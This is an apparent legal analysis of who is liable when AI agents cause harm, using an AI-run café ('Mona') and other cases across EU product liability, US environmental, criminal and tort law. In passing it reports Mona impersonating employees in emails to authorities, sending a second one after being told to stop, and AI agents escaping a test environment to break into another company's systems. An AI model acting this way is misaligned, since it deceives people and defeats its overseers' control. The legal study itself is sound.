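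The head of Andon Labs could be liable despite never having met the haulier, since Hanousek was convicted despite not being at the site. A jury would have to decide whether a reasonable person in charge would have let Mona hire a waste company without anyone checking its licence. It might well answer no, since the check takes a few minutes and Mona is known to prefer the cheapest option. Someone who had read the contract, noticed that the licence was missing and done nothing could face the more serious charge of a knowing violation.

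### When the AI agent runs a subsidiary

Suppose Andon Labs had put the café in a subsidiary that owned little more than a coffee machine and a few tables. The subsidiary would have signed the lease and the waste contract, so it would be the party that arranged the disposal, but it could not pay to clean up a lake. To recover the cost from Andon Labs, the government would have to show either that the corporate veil should be pierced or that Andon Labs is liable for its own conduct.

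Piercing the veil would be difficult. A common argument for it is that the parent gave the subsidiary too little money, but Akey and Appel cite research finding that this is rarely, if ever, enough on its own. The government would want evidence that the companies had mixed their funds or that Andon Labs had created the subsidiary to deceive someone.

The second route is more promising, and it depends on whose AI agent Mona is. If people at Andon Labs write Mona's instructions, choose its model and can switch it off, and none of them has a job at the subsidiary, then Mona looks like a manager who wears only the parent's hat. The Supreme Court's phrase does not strictly fit, because Mona cannot be a legal agent. But a parent that uses its own software to manage a café's waste manages it as directly as a parent that sends an employee, and a court could find that the parent conducts the operations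 itself.

Andon Labs could weaken this argument by having the subsidiary hold Mona's account, pay for it and appoint a person to instruct Mona. The AI agent would then be the subsidiary's equipment. If that person also worked for Andon Labs, the presumption about shared directors and officers would help the parent, since a court would assume that the instructions came from the subsidiary. The parent would then have no formal role in handling waste, even if the café operated as before.

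The parent's instructions to Mona also matter. A spending limit looks like ordinary financial oversight, and a general policy that all contractors must have licences should also be safe. Telling Mona to drop the licensed haulier because he is too expensive looks much more like the Kayser-Roth case. Telling it to drop the unlicensed one is also a decision about waste disposal, so even a parent that steps in to prevent pollution takes on some legal risk if it later misses something.

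AI agents make the line between advice and orders harder to draw. CPC avoided liability because the people at the plant could read Williams's memos and ignore them. An AI agent will usually treat a message from the parent's staff as an instruction and carry it out within seconds. A memo that would be advice to a human manager could therefore be direction when sent to Mona. Mona does sometimes ignore instructions, as the second false email showed, but that would be an awkward defence for Andon Labs.

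A parent that wants to avoid liability would therefore write a sensible general policy, hand the AI agent over to the subsidiary and stay out of the waste contracts. A rule that treated the power to rewrite an AI agent's instructions as operation of the facility, even if the parent never used that power, would remove much of the incentive to do this. But it would largely restore the ability-to-control test, which the Supreme Court rejected for parents in 1998, so it would probably take an act of Congress.

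### Lower penalties for owners who look

An EPA policy rewards oversight more directly. It divides a civil penalty into two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one that takes back the money the violator saved. The agency can waive the first part for a business that finds and reports its own violation and meets nine conditions. If the business found the violation by chance but meets the other eight conditions, the reduction is 75%. In both cases the agency may still collect the money saved, but it will not recommend criminal prosecution.

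To get the 100% reduction rather than 75%, a business must find the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system. For either reduction, the discovery must be voluntary, so a violation found through a test the law already requires does not count. The business must report the violation in writing within 21 days, and before a regulator or somebody else would have found it. It normally has 60 days to correct the problem, and must take steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. The policy excludes repeat violations (generally within three years at the same site) and violations that caused serious actual harm or broke an existing order or agreement.

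Invented numbers show how much the systematic check is worth. Suppose the unlicensed haulier saved the café $500 and the penalty for seriousness would be $20,000. An owner that is caught pays $20,500. An owner that reports the violation pays $500 if it found it through a regular audit and $5,500 if it found it by accident. If owners care only about money, one that found the violation through an audit will report it whenever the chance of being caught is above about 2.4% (500 divided by 20,500). One that found it by accident will report it only if that chance is above about 27%. The cost of correcting the problem would raise both figures.

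A regular check therefore lowers the cost of reporting violations and makes them easier to find. It need not be expensive, since a second program could check that each haulier Mona hires is on the public register of licences and alert a person if one is missing. For businesses with 100 or fewer employees, such as the florist's shop, a separate policy offers to remove or greatly reduce penalties for violations they find and report.

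The policy would be less useful once the grease was in the lake. People who live nearby might complain first, the agency might consider the harm serious, and a lower penalty does not pay for the clean-up. But the EPA has rarely applied the exclusion for serious harm. Nearly 28,000 facilities reported violations between 1995 and 2020, and the agency refused relief because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times, according to EHS Daily Advisor. One of those cases involved an employee's death. According to the National Law Review, the agency's inspector general has since recommended better screening of the reports, so the small number of refusals may partly reflect a lack of scrutiny.

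The 21-day limit is hard to apply to a business run by an AI agent, because it starts when an "officer, director, employee or agent" of the business has good objective grounds to suspect a violation. Suppose the haulier mentions in an email that he has no licence, Mona files the email, and a person at Andon Labs reads it two months later. If Mona counts as an agent, the deadline passed before any human knew about it. If Mona does not, as the usual legal meaning of the word suggests, the 21 days begin only when a person reads the email, so an owner loses nothing under this condition by leaving Mona's inbox unread.

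The EPA could solve this by running the deadline from when the AI agent receives the information. Owners would then have to read what their agents receive at least every three weeks or give up the reduction. That seems a reasonable requirement for a business that has chosen to let software read its mail, though it would be hard on the florist, who may not know that the inbox exists.

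## Product liability: the European Union's 2024 directive applied to AI agents

Fines for unsafe food and polluted water go to the state, so the customer who spent three days in hospital needs a separate claim for damages. In the European Union, the best claim is usually product liability, because the customer does not have to prove that anybody was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product. Under it, the customer can sue the café over the sandwich and the developer over the AI agent that let the sandwich spoil.

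The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which left products from that day under neither directive until the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it. The new rules will cover sandwiches the café makes after 8 December, but Mona has been in service since April and would come under them only if Andon Labs changed it so much that it counted as a new product. Otherwise Mona stays under the 1985 rules, and lawyers long disagreed about whether those covered software at all.

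### Software, information and open source

Software is a product however the developer supplies it, so an AI agent that runs on a remote server for a monthly fee qualifies just as a program on a disc does. The company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer, even if it built the system only for its own use, as Andon Labs did with Mona.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds an exempt model into an AI agent and sells the agent, the company is liable for the model's defects, but the model's publishers are not.

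Under the directive's preamble, information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. A developer might therefore argue that a sandwich preparation schedule is only information, like a recipe. That argument would be fair for a chatbot that told a barista how long ham keeps. It is weaker for an AI agent that buys the cold plate, writes the schedule and sends the staff their instructions, because the preamble also recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". Courts will have to decide when an agent's output is more than information.

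### Defects that appear after the sale

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, given how the manufacturer presented the product and how people can be expected to use it, including foreseeable carelessness. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so Andon Labs could not cure a defect in its Pion platform by stating in the manual that the software sometimes fails to track food left on the counter.

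The court must also consider any ability the product has to learn or acquire new features after the sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This largely rules out the excuse that nobody can predict what an AI model will do. Andon Labs may not have foreseen the cold plate, but it built Mona to find its own solutions.

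A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. The developer of a hosted AI agent always has that ability, so the developer is responsible for the agent as it was on the day of the accident.

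The directive is less clear about which missing updates count. The article mentions updates "necessary to maintain safety", while the preamble mostly discusses cybersecurity and says that the directive creates no duty to supply updates. Under the article's wording, a developer that did nothing for a year after learning that its AI agent lost track of old stock would struggle to avoid liability. A developer could reduce this risk by selling software it cannot update, but that would make the software less safe. Few developers of AI agents are likely to do this, since they make their money from hosted services.

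### When an owner becomes a manufacturer

The manufacturer of a defective component and the manufacturer of the whole product are both liable. For Pion, the component manufacturer would be the company that trained the model, and the product manufacturer would be Andon Labs. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the customer can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and if there is neither, a fulfilment service provider. A fulfilment service provider must do at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, so the category doesn't fit software delivered over the internet. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name its supplier or another responsible company within a month. If a European florist subscribed to Pion directly from San Francisco, the customer might find no European company to sue over the software.

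The florist can join this list by modifying Pion, though not merely by using it. The directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, as the manufacturer of the modified product. Specific product safety rules may define which changes are substantial. Where they do not, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

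Telling Pion to sell more tulips is ordinary use. Connecting it to a deep fryer that Andon Labs never meant it to control is probably a substantial modification. The florist could then avoid liability only by proving that the harm came from a part of Pion that she had not affected. (She might also object that she had not put Pion into service, because the directive reserves that term for the first use of a product that was not already on the market. But the preamble treats a substantially modified product as new.)

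A spending limit or a rule that a person must approve emails should not count as a substantial modification, because it lowers the risk of harm. Under the directive, owners therefore risk liability for modifying their AI agents only when they extend what the agents can do. American environmental law is less sensible, since even a good order about a subsidiary's waste can add to a parent company's legal risk.

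### Getting evidence out of the developer

The customer has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. That would be nearly impossible without seeing Mona's instructions, so the directive allows a claimant with a plausible case to ask for a disclosure order. The defendant must then hand over relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean creating new documents. For example, Andon Labs might have to turn months of logs into a readable account of what information Mona had about the cold plate.

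The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, if the product did not comply with a mandatory rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

Some claimants will still be unable to prove their case because the technology is too complex. If the difficulties are excessive, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. The preamble's examples include a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. This relaxation matters most in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability, and less where claimants already need to show only that something is more likely than not.

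Disclosure is limited because a developer cannot disclose tests it never ran. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability discourages AI developers from investigating their own models, and that strict liability worsens the problem because it makes evidence that a model causes harm more expensive to possess. The presumptions partly counteract this, since a developer without test results will struggle to rebut them.

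### The customer against the café

The claim over the sandwich is fairly simple. The café made it, it was unsafe to eat, and the breach of food law that might lead to a prosecution also helps to establish the defect. It is harder to show that the sandwich made the customer ill, rather than something else, such as oysters eaten the night before. If leftovers from the same batch contain the same bacteria, the court may find that the eaten sandwich was defective even if it was never tested. Once the defect is established, the court presumes causation if the illness is one that the bacteria typically cause.

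The café would win if it proved that the sandwich was probably sound when sold and spoiled during an afternoon in the customer's car. It cannot argue that the sandwich was sound when the barista made it, because the sandwich spoiled before the café supplied it. It also cannot argue that scientific knowledge was too limited to discover the defect, because food scientists know that bacteria grow on warm ham.

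Damage includes hospital bills, lost wages and, if national law compensates it, pain and suffering. It makes no difference that Mona ran the kitchen or how careful the owner was. The 1985 directive would have produced much the same result. If the café were a separate company, it might be unable to pay, so the customer would want a second defendant.

### The customer against the developer

Putting the café in a subsidiary protects Andon Labs less under the directive than it does in American environmental law. As the developer of Mona, Andon Labs would be liable for its own defective product, so the customer would not need to pierce the corporate veil.

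In the florist example, where the florist makes the sandwiches and Andon Labs supplies Pion, the customer would have to show that Pion was unsafe because it let food stay on the counter too long. If Andon Labs had advertised Pion for cafés, people could reasonably expect it to track when the staff made each sandwich. That expectation would be much weaker if the company had sold Pion only for flower shops and the florist had added the sandwiches herself.

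Even if she should have noticed the smell, that would not reduce Andon Labs' liability to the customer, because a manufacturer's liability can be reduced only for the customer's own fault, not for a third party's act or omission.

Andon Labs might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. The court would test this claim against the most advanced knowledge accessible at any time while Pion was under the company's control, regardless of what its own engineers knew. Here, the company's staff had already linked Mona's repeated orders to its limited memory. Member states may exclude this defence, and Finland does.

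The company that trained the model has a better chance of avoiding liability. A component manufacturer is not liable if the defect results from the design of the whole product or from the instructions of the product's manufacturer. When Pion forgets a tray of sandwiches, the model's developer can point out that Andon Labs designed the system for storing old information. That argument would be harder to make if the model had invented a temperature reading. If both companies and the florist are liable, the customer can collect the full amount from any of them.

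### Why the other violations fall outside

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used exclusively for work.

The false email fails both tests. The licensing department is not a human being and suffered none of these losses. The two employees whose names Mona used are human beings, but a violation of privacy is not enough by itself, so one of them would have to suffer something like a diagnosed anxiety disorder to have a claim.

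The grease discharge would also produce few claims. A fine is not property damage, and Andon Labs could not recover it from the model's developer because companies cannot claim under the directive. The authority that cleans the lake could not claim either. A swimmer who fell ill or someone whose private boat the grease had ruined could sue if they could trace the harm to a defect in Mona. That might be possible if Mona had ignored the missing licence, but the haulier would be much easier to sue.

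The false refund promise costs the customer only money, and the directive's preamble excludes pure economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. This exclusion covers most of the mistakes an AI agent in an office or online shop is likely to make. For these losses, the customer must rely on contract law, negligence or other claims under national law.

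### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

A directive needs national legislation to take effect between private parties, and most member states are late. By September 2026, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had completed that legislation, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) of the law firm Reed Smith. Another twelve countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

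Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, five days before the deadline. Sweden will be slightly late: a parliamentary committee backed the bill in November, but the new rules are to apply only from 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). People harmed by products in Sweden before then will probably have to rely on the old law.

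National laws will also differ a little, although the directive is meant to prevent this. Sweden and Finland have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, so their courts may help claimants more readily. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive permits the omission. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

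The Commission had planned a second law for claims based on fault. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have applied to any kind of loss that national law compensates, including lost money, and to owners as well as developers. The claimant would still have had to prove that the defendant had broken a duty of care. But if the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the harm. The proposal would also have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

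This would have given owners a stronger reason to supervise. For high-risk systems, the listed breaches included failing to monitor the system as its instructions required. Mona would probably not have been high-risk, and for other systems the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove. Even so, an owner who had ignored the instructions would have found it harder to argue that supervision would have made no difference.

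The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law when the European Parliament debated the subject in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. The Act lets regulators fine companies that break its rules, but it does not compensate a customer who has lost a deposit.

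### American courts and the meaning of "product"

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law and generally covers products but not services. Courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan notes that a Missouri appeals court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product in 2025. In 2023, a federal judge in California accepted that certain design features of social media platforms were products, but a state judge there held that the platforms were not.

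The first major ruling on a chatbot built on a large language model was *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal court in Florida held that the app was a product, at least for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The European directive makes a similar distinction between software and information. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it let the claim continue without deciding whether the app was defective.

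Even if AI agents are products, American product liability applies only to companies that sell or distribute them. Andon Labs has never sold Mona, so an American customer could bring a product liability claim over the sandwich but would need another theory, such as negligence, to sue over Mona. The European directive also covers products that a company develops for its own use.

American product liability is also less strict than it sounds. Under one common test, the court asks whether the risks of a design outweigh its benefits and whether a safer design was feasible, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careful.

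### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the main question by declaring AI systems to be products under federal law. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties, and strictly liable for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to people who use or misuse them in foreseeable ways.

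The bill defines harm much more widely than the European directive does, and includes financial and reputational injury. The definition would therefore cover the customer who lost a deposit and the employees whose names Mona used, though they would still have to prove one of the developer's failings. The bill allows individuals and attorneys general to sue but does not mention businesses as possible claimants, even though its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

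Under the bill, the florist would count as a deployer. She would be liable as a developer only if she substantially modified Pion, or if she intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use and the misuse caused the harm. Using Pion as its developer intended is neither substantial modification nor misuse. The bill expressly provides that a change that only reduces a risk is not a substantial modification. The European directive only implies this for spending limits and approval steps.

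If the florist had done neither and Andon Labs was in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss her from the case if she asked. If Andon Labs was insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction, she could be liable to the same extent as Andon Labs, but could seek reimbursement from it. This rule helps victims, but it gives her more reason to check Andon Labs' finances than what Pion is doing. She might supervise Pion perfectly and still have to pay for a defect because Andon Labs had gone bankrupt.

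The bill concerns harm from AI systems, and it does not classify the sandwich as an AI system. Her ordinary liability for selling bad food is separate.

### Failures of monitoring and release

Ramakrishnan objects that product liability directs attention to the finished product when the failure may lie in how a company tested, released or monitored it. He quotes a standard California jury instruction under which jurors consider the feasibility and cost of a safer alternative design. That test makes sense if a developer told its model to please users whatever the consequences, but less sense if the harmful tendency emerged in training, where an automated process finds the model's internal settings, and the developer's mistake was to release the model without enough testing.

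Poor monitoring is even harder to treat as a product defect. Suppose employees at Andon Labs watch for alarms from all the shops that use Pion, and one of them ignores the florist's fridge alarm for a whole weekend. Pion detected the problem and reported it correctly, so it is difficult to call its design defective. The same difficulty arises if a developer gives a powerful model to a customer who is plainly unfit to use it. Negligence law can deal with both cases because its test is whether the company behaved reasonably.

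Supporters of product liability reply that the law can be adapted. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor whom Ramakrishnan describes as probably the most prominent defender of applying product liability to AI, points out that a claimant can already use a developer's choices about data and testing as evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan agrees, but worries that jurors will misjudge the importance of those choices if the judge tells them to consider a product's design. He thinks it reasonable to propose reshaping the doctrine but doubts that courts or legislatures will soon abandon its focus on design.

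The *AI LEAD Act* defines design to include training, testing, auditing and unexpected behaviours. The European directive does not require a safer alternative design, because defectiveness depends on the safety people may expect, and its rules on updates cover some failures after release. Neither text clearly covers an employee who ignores an alarm. The directive can treat a digital service as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, but a person watching a screen may not qualify. The customer would then have to add a negligence claim, which the directive allows. Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore a better reason to keep negligence alongside product liability than to keep AI agents out of product liability.

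### What remains for the owner to do

The florist is strictly liable for the sandwiches she makes, so checking the cold plate saves her money. But the directive does not make her liable when Pion injures someone without using anything she made, however inattentive she was. Suppose Pion switches on the pest fumigator in her greenhouse while a customer is inside. Andon Labs has to pay if Pion was defective, but the customer can recover from the florist only for negligence or under another rule of national law.

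The florist's supervision might still matter when the defendants divide the damages. A company that has compensated the victim can seek money from others liable under the directive, with the shares set by national law. Andon Labs could therefore ask the florist to contribute to the damages for the sandwich, and her temperature records would help her argue for a small share. It could not use this right in the fumigator case, because she did not manufacture anything that caused the injury.

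Andon Labs can fill that gap by contract. No term can limit the company's liability to the injured customer, but the contract could require the florist to keep people out of the greenhouse and check Pion's schedule every morning, and to reimburse the company if she does not. The *AI LEAD Act* would make such terms riskier for a developer because it would ban contracts with deployers that unreasonably limit the developer's liability. Without such a term, a florist who cares only about her liability under the directive has little reason to do more than use Pion for its intended purpose and leave its settings alone.

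Andon Labs, by contrast, has good reason to build checks into the product. It could have Pion sell sandwiches only when a temperature sensor is working, and it could apply what it learned from a failure in one shop to all the others. But its staff in San Francisco cannot see that a barista has left the sensor in the fridge and the sandwiches on the counter.

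## Break-ins by AI agents and offences that require intent

The authorities can act against the café over bad food, and the customer can claim for a hospital stay, even if nobody at the café meant any harm. Fraud, impersonation and computer hacking, however, require a mental element. AI agents can now do the things these offences describe without any human intending them.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the AI agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. No human had told them to do it, as Stan (2026) points out in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*

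OpenAI built and ran these AI agents itself, so it could not blame a customer or a supplier. Even so, it is doubtful that anyone committed a crime.

### How a company comes to have a guilty mind

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Some of its other offences require only that the defendant was reckless about the damage, and some require no particular state of mind about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. Victims can sue under the Act only for conduct that violates it, so the intent requirement would be an obstacle for Hugging Face as well as for a prosecutor.

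A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute its employees' knowledge and intent to it. The leading case is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909). Two of the railway's managers had broken a federal statute by secretly refunding part of the published freight rate on sugar. The railway objected that a conviction would punish innocent shareholders. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the "old and exploded" doctrine that a corporation cannot commit a crime. It upheld the conviction, treating the managers' knowledge and purposes as the railway's own.

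Federal courts now generally convict a company if an employee committed the offence within the scope of employment and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company. Some courts have also combined what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court accepted that a bank could know something that no single employee knew in full. Combining employees' knowledge does not help a prosecutor if no employee had any of it.

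The argument that nobody is liable for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face has four steps:

1. Hacking is an offence only if someone accessed the computer intentionally.
2. An AI agent is not a person, so it cannot commit the offence, and it is not an employee whose intent counts as the company's.
3. No human at the company intended the break-in.
4. Therefore neither the company nor anyone in it committed the offence.

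Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the problem goes beyond hacking. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He has since called for three changes to the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

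The argument does not protect people who use AI agents to commit crimes on purpose. Under federal law, someone who wilfully causes another to do a criminal act is as guilty as if they had done it themselves, and using software should make no difference. Hugging Face could also sue OpenAI for failing to isolate the test properly. But much of its loss was probably the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, and negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss.

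Companies that replace managers with software benefit from this gap. If a program had generated the sugar refunds without any manager's knowledge, prosecutors would have had no human purpose to attribute to the railway.

### Reading intent from conduct

Daniel Gervais and John Nay reply that courts can infer an AI system's intent from its conduct. Courts already do this with people, because nobody can observe an intention directly. If a man climbs through a window at night with a crowbar, a jury can infer his intent without a confession. An AI agent may leave better evidence than a person does, including its instructions, a log of its actions and sometimes a written explanation of its plan. That explanation may not reflect what actually produced the action, but people's accounts of their own motives are unreliable too.

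Legislators have already started to describe AI behaviour in terms of human crimes. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. New York's RAISE Act has a similar definition that refers to crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Both laws require developers to adopt safety protocols, as Ramakrishnan notes, but neither makes anyone guilty of the model's "crime".

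Even if a court inferred that an AI agent meant to get into a computer, it would still need a reason to treat that intent as the company's. In *New York Central* the intent attributed to the company was that of human employees. A court hearing a claim for damages could extend the rule to AI agents by analogy, as Lior proposes for vicarious liability. A criminal court has much less freedom to do so, because American federal judges cannot create crimes and usually resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Extending the rule to AI agents in criminal cases should therefore be left to Congress.

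Ayres and Balkin's objective standards avoid the question of what the AI agent intended, for example by presuming that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. This works well for damages and regulatory penalties but is harder to defend for a crime such as fraud, because the public understands a conviction to mean that the defendant was dishonest. If the company was only careless about its AI agent, a separate offence with a lower penalty would describe the company's conduct more accurately.

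### Wrongs that negligence law leaves out

Most claimants want money rather than a conviction, so they could sue for negligence, which does not require intent. They would often lose, as Ramakrishnan explains, because the law protects people's money and liberty largely through torts that do require it.

He illustrates this with *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which a lender lost money after relying on accountants' careless audit of a client's finances. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the accountants had no special relationship with it. A developer whose AI agent defrauds a stranger is in the same legal position as the accountants. Under ordinary doctrine, the developer is also in the same position as a stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and says clever-sounding things about the markets. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice has no claim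 against the trader.

In another of his examples, a developer supplies a shop with an AI agent that identifies suspected shoplifters and locks the doors before they can leave. The agent detains an innocent customer. False imprisonment requires intent, and most common-law courts do not recognise a negligent form of it, so the customer has no claim against the developer for failing to test the system.

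The customer would probably have a stronger claim against the shop. If an owner installs a machine to lock people in, it intends somebody to be locked in, even if it did not have this customer in mind. Owners are therefore more likely to be liable when they give an AI agent a task that is harmful unless the facts justify it than when they give it a task such as running a café.

To close the gap, Ramakrishnan proposes that AI developers have a duty to take care not to create and release AI agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did it. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing financial loss because it would cover far too much. Even a duty not to help others commit fraud would be too wide, because a programmer who taught a teenager to code might then have to defend a lawsuit if the teenager used those skills for fraud.

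He would make this duty easier to enforce by letting a claim go to a jury on proof of the behaviour alone. A victim of fraud by an AI agent would not have to identify which test the developer had skipped. He argues that it is fair to hold developers to the duty because many of them have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour. This argument is stronger against OpenAI than against a small company that builds agent software on somebody else's model.

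This is the most practical of the replies for claims between private parties. The court would examine the developer's care and would not have to pretend that software can be guilty. Judges could adopt the duty without waiting for legislation. Its main weakness for an AI-run café is that it is aimed at developers. Ramakrishnan suggests other companies in the supply chain might owe similar but more limited duties. Imposing one on an owner would be reasonable after a clear warning, because the owner then knows something about its AI agent that the developer may not.

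### AI agents built to follow the law

Another way to deal with the gap is to prevent AI agents from committing the wrong. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of important laws and refuse users' orders to break them. The law would give AI agents duties without giving them rights. The proposal is partly a response to the danger of perfectly obedient software in government, where soldiers and officials have checked those in power by refusing illegal orders.

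Such an AI agent would also be useful in a café. Most employees know without reading a statute that they should not write to the authorities in a colleague's name, and an AI model can learn the same rule. The grease discharge would be more difficult, because hiring a haulier is legal in itself and the AI agent would have to suspect that he had no licence and then check.

No developer can guarantee that an AI agent will obey. Mona, for example, sent a second false email after being told directly to stop. A law-abiding design also doesn't compensate anyone when it fails, but it could give courts a useful standard for judging owners. If AI agents trained to obey the law were widely available, an owner that chose one without this training would struggle to show that it had chosen carefully. However, an owner might rely too much on the training and stop checking the agent, much as Park relied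 on his dependable subordinates.

### The false email

Swedish law has an offence that fits Mona's emails fairly well. Someone who unlawfully uses another person's identifying details to pose as them, and so causes them harm or inconvenience, faces a fine or up to two years in prison. A human manager who wrote to the licensing department in a colleague's name could be guilty if this harmed or inconvenienced the colleague. But the offence requires intent, and nothing published suggests that any human at Andon Labs intended either email.

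Sweden can also fine businesses that fail to do what they reasonably could to prevent crimes in their operations. The fine requires that someone committed a crime, so although it would otherwise suit Mona's emails well, it can't apply if no human had the intent. Britain's newer offence of failing to prevent fraud has the same limitation, because it depends on a fraud by an employee or another associated person.

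The result in the United States would depend on the statute. It is a federal offence to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. If the café's human manager had done so to get a quicker reply, the manager could be guilty, and so could the company, because the manager was trying to help the business. California's offence of online impersonation applies only if the purpose is to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. Even a human manager might be innocent of that offence if they only wanted a faster answer.

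Gervais and Nay's approach would make it easy to find that Mona had the intent required for the federal offence, given its stated reason for using a colleague's name. Connecting that intent to a defendant would be harder. A prosecutor could use the Air Canada decision to argue that whatever Mona writes is the company's statement. The company would then have made a false statement, but the prosecutor would still need to find someone there who knew it was false.

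The person who corrected Mona after the first email did not necessarily know about the second, since someone can know that an AI agent has misbehaved without knowing that it will do so again. But if a colleague had noticed the second email in a queue of outgoing messages and let it be sent, the company could be at serious risk of conviction, because it would have sent the false statement and one of its employees would have known that it was false.

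This is awkward for owners who want a person to approve every email to the authorities, because the law does nothing to encourage that person to read the emails carefully. A careful reader will notice the false name and stop the email, so no offence occurs. Someone who approves every email without reading it does not know about the false name and therefore still lacks the mental element. The person at risk is the one who notices the false name and approves the email anyway, which seems right.

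Wilful blindness helps only a little in holding owners liable. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court required the defendant to have believed that a fact was highly probable and to have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An owner who expected more false emails after the first and switched off email notifications might meet this test, but one who is merely bored by approving emails does not.

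European data protection law deals with the false email better. Andon Labs is responsible for how its systems use its employees' personal data, including their names. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an authority can fine a company for a negligent breach as well as an intentional one. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that the authority does not have to show that the company's management acted or even knew about the breach. Andon Labs could argue that it had no reason to expect the first email, but it would have difficulty denying that it was careless about the second.

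Under this rule, an owner that reads the outgoing mail, finds the first email and blocks the second has good evidence that it took care. The two employees could also claim compensation from the company, but they would have to prove that they had suffered damage.

### The Californian statute on autonomous AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants in civil claims from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system that allegedly caused the harm. Defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that they took ordinary care, or that the claimant was partly at fault.

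AB 316 does not change the standard of fault or the kinds of harm for which people can claim. Existing law still determines when owners and developers must pay. The owner's oversight matters as much as before, mainly as evidence of ordinary care in a negligence claim.

The statute is therefore less helpful for wrongs that require intent. If a customer sues the café for fraud, she has to prove that someone intended to deceive her. If the café denies this, it is arguing that she has not proved part of her case, rather than blaming Mona's autonomy. A court might read the statute more generously and refuse to let the café rely on the absence of a human decision, but the wording addresses defences and does not create new claims.

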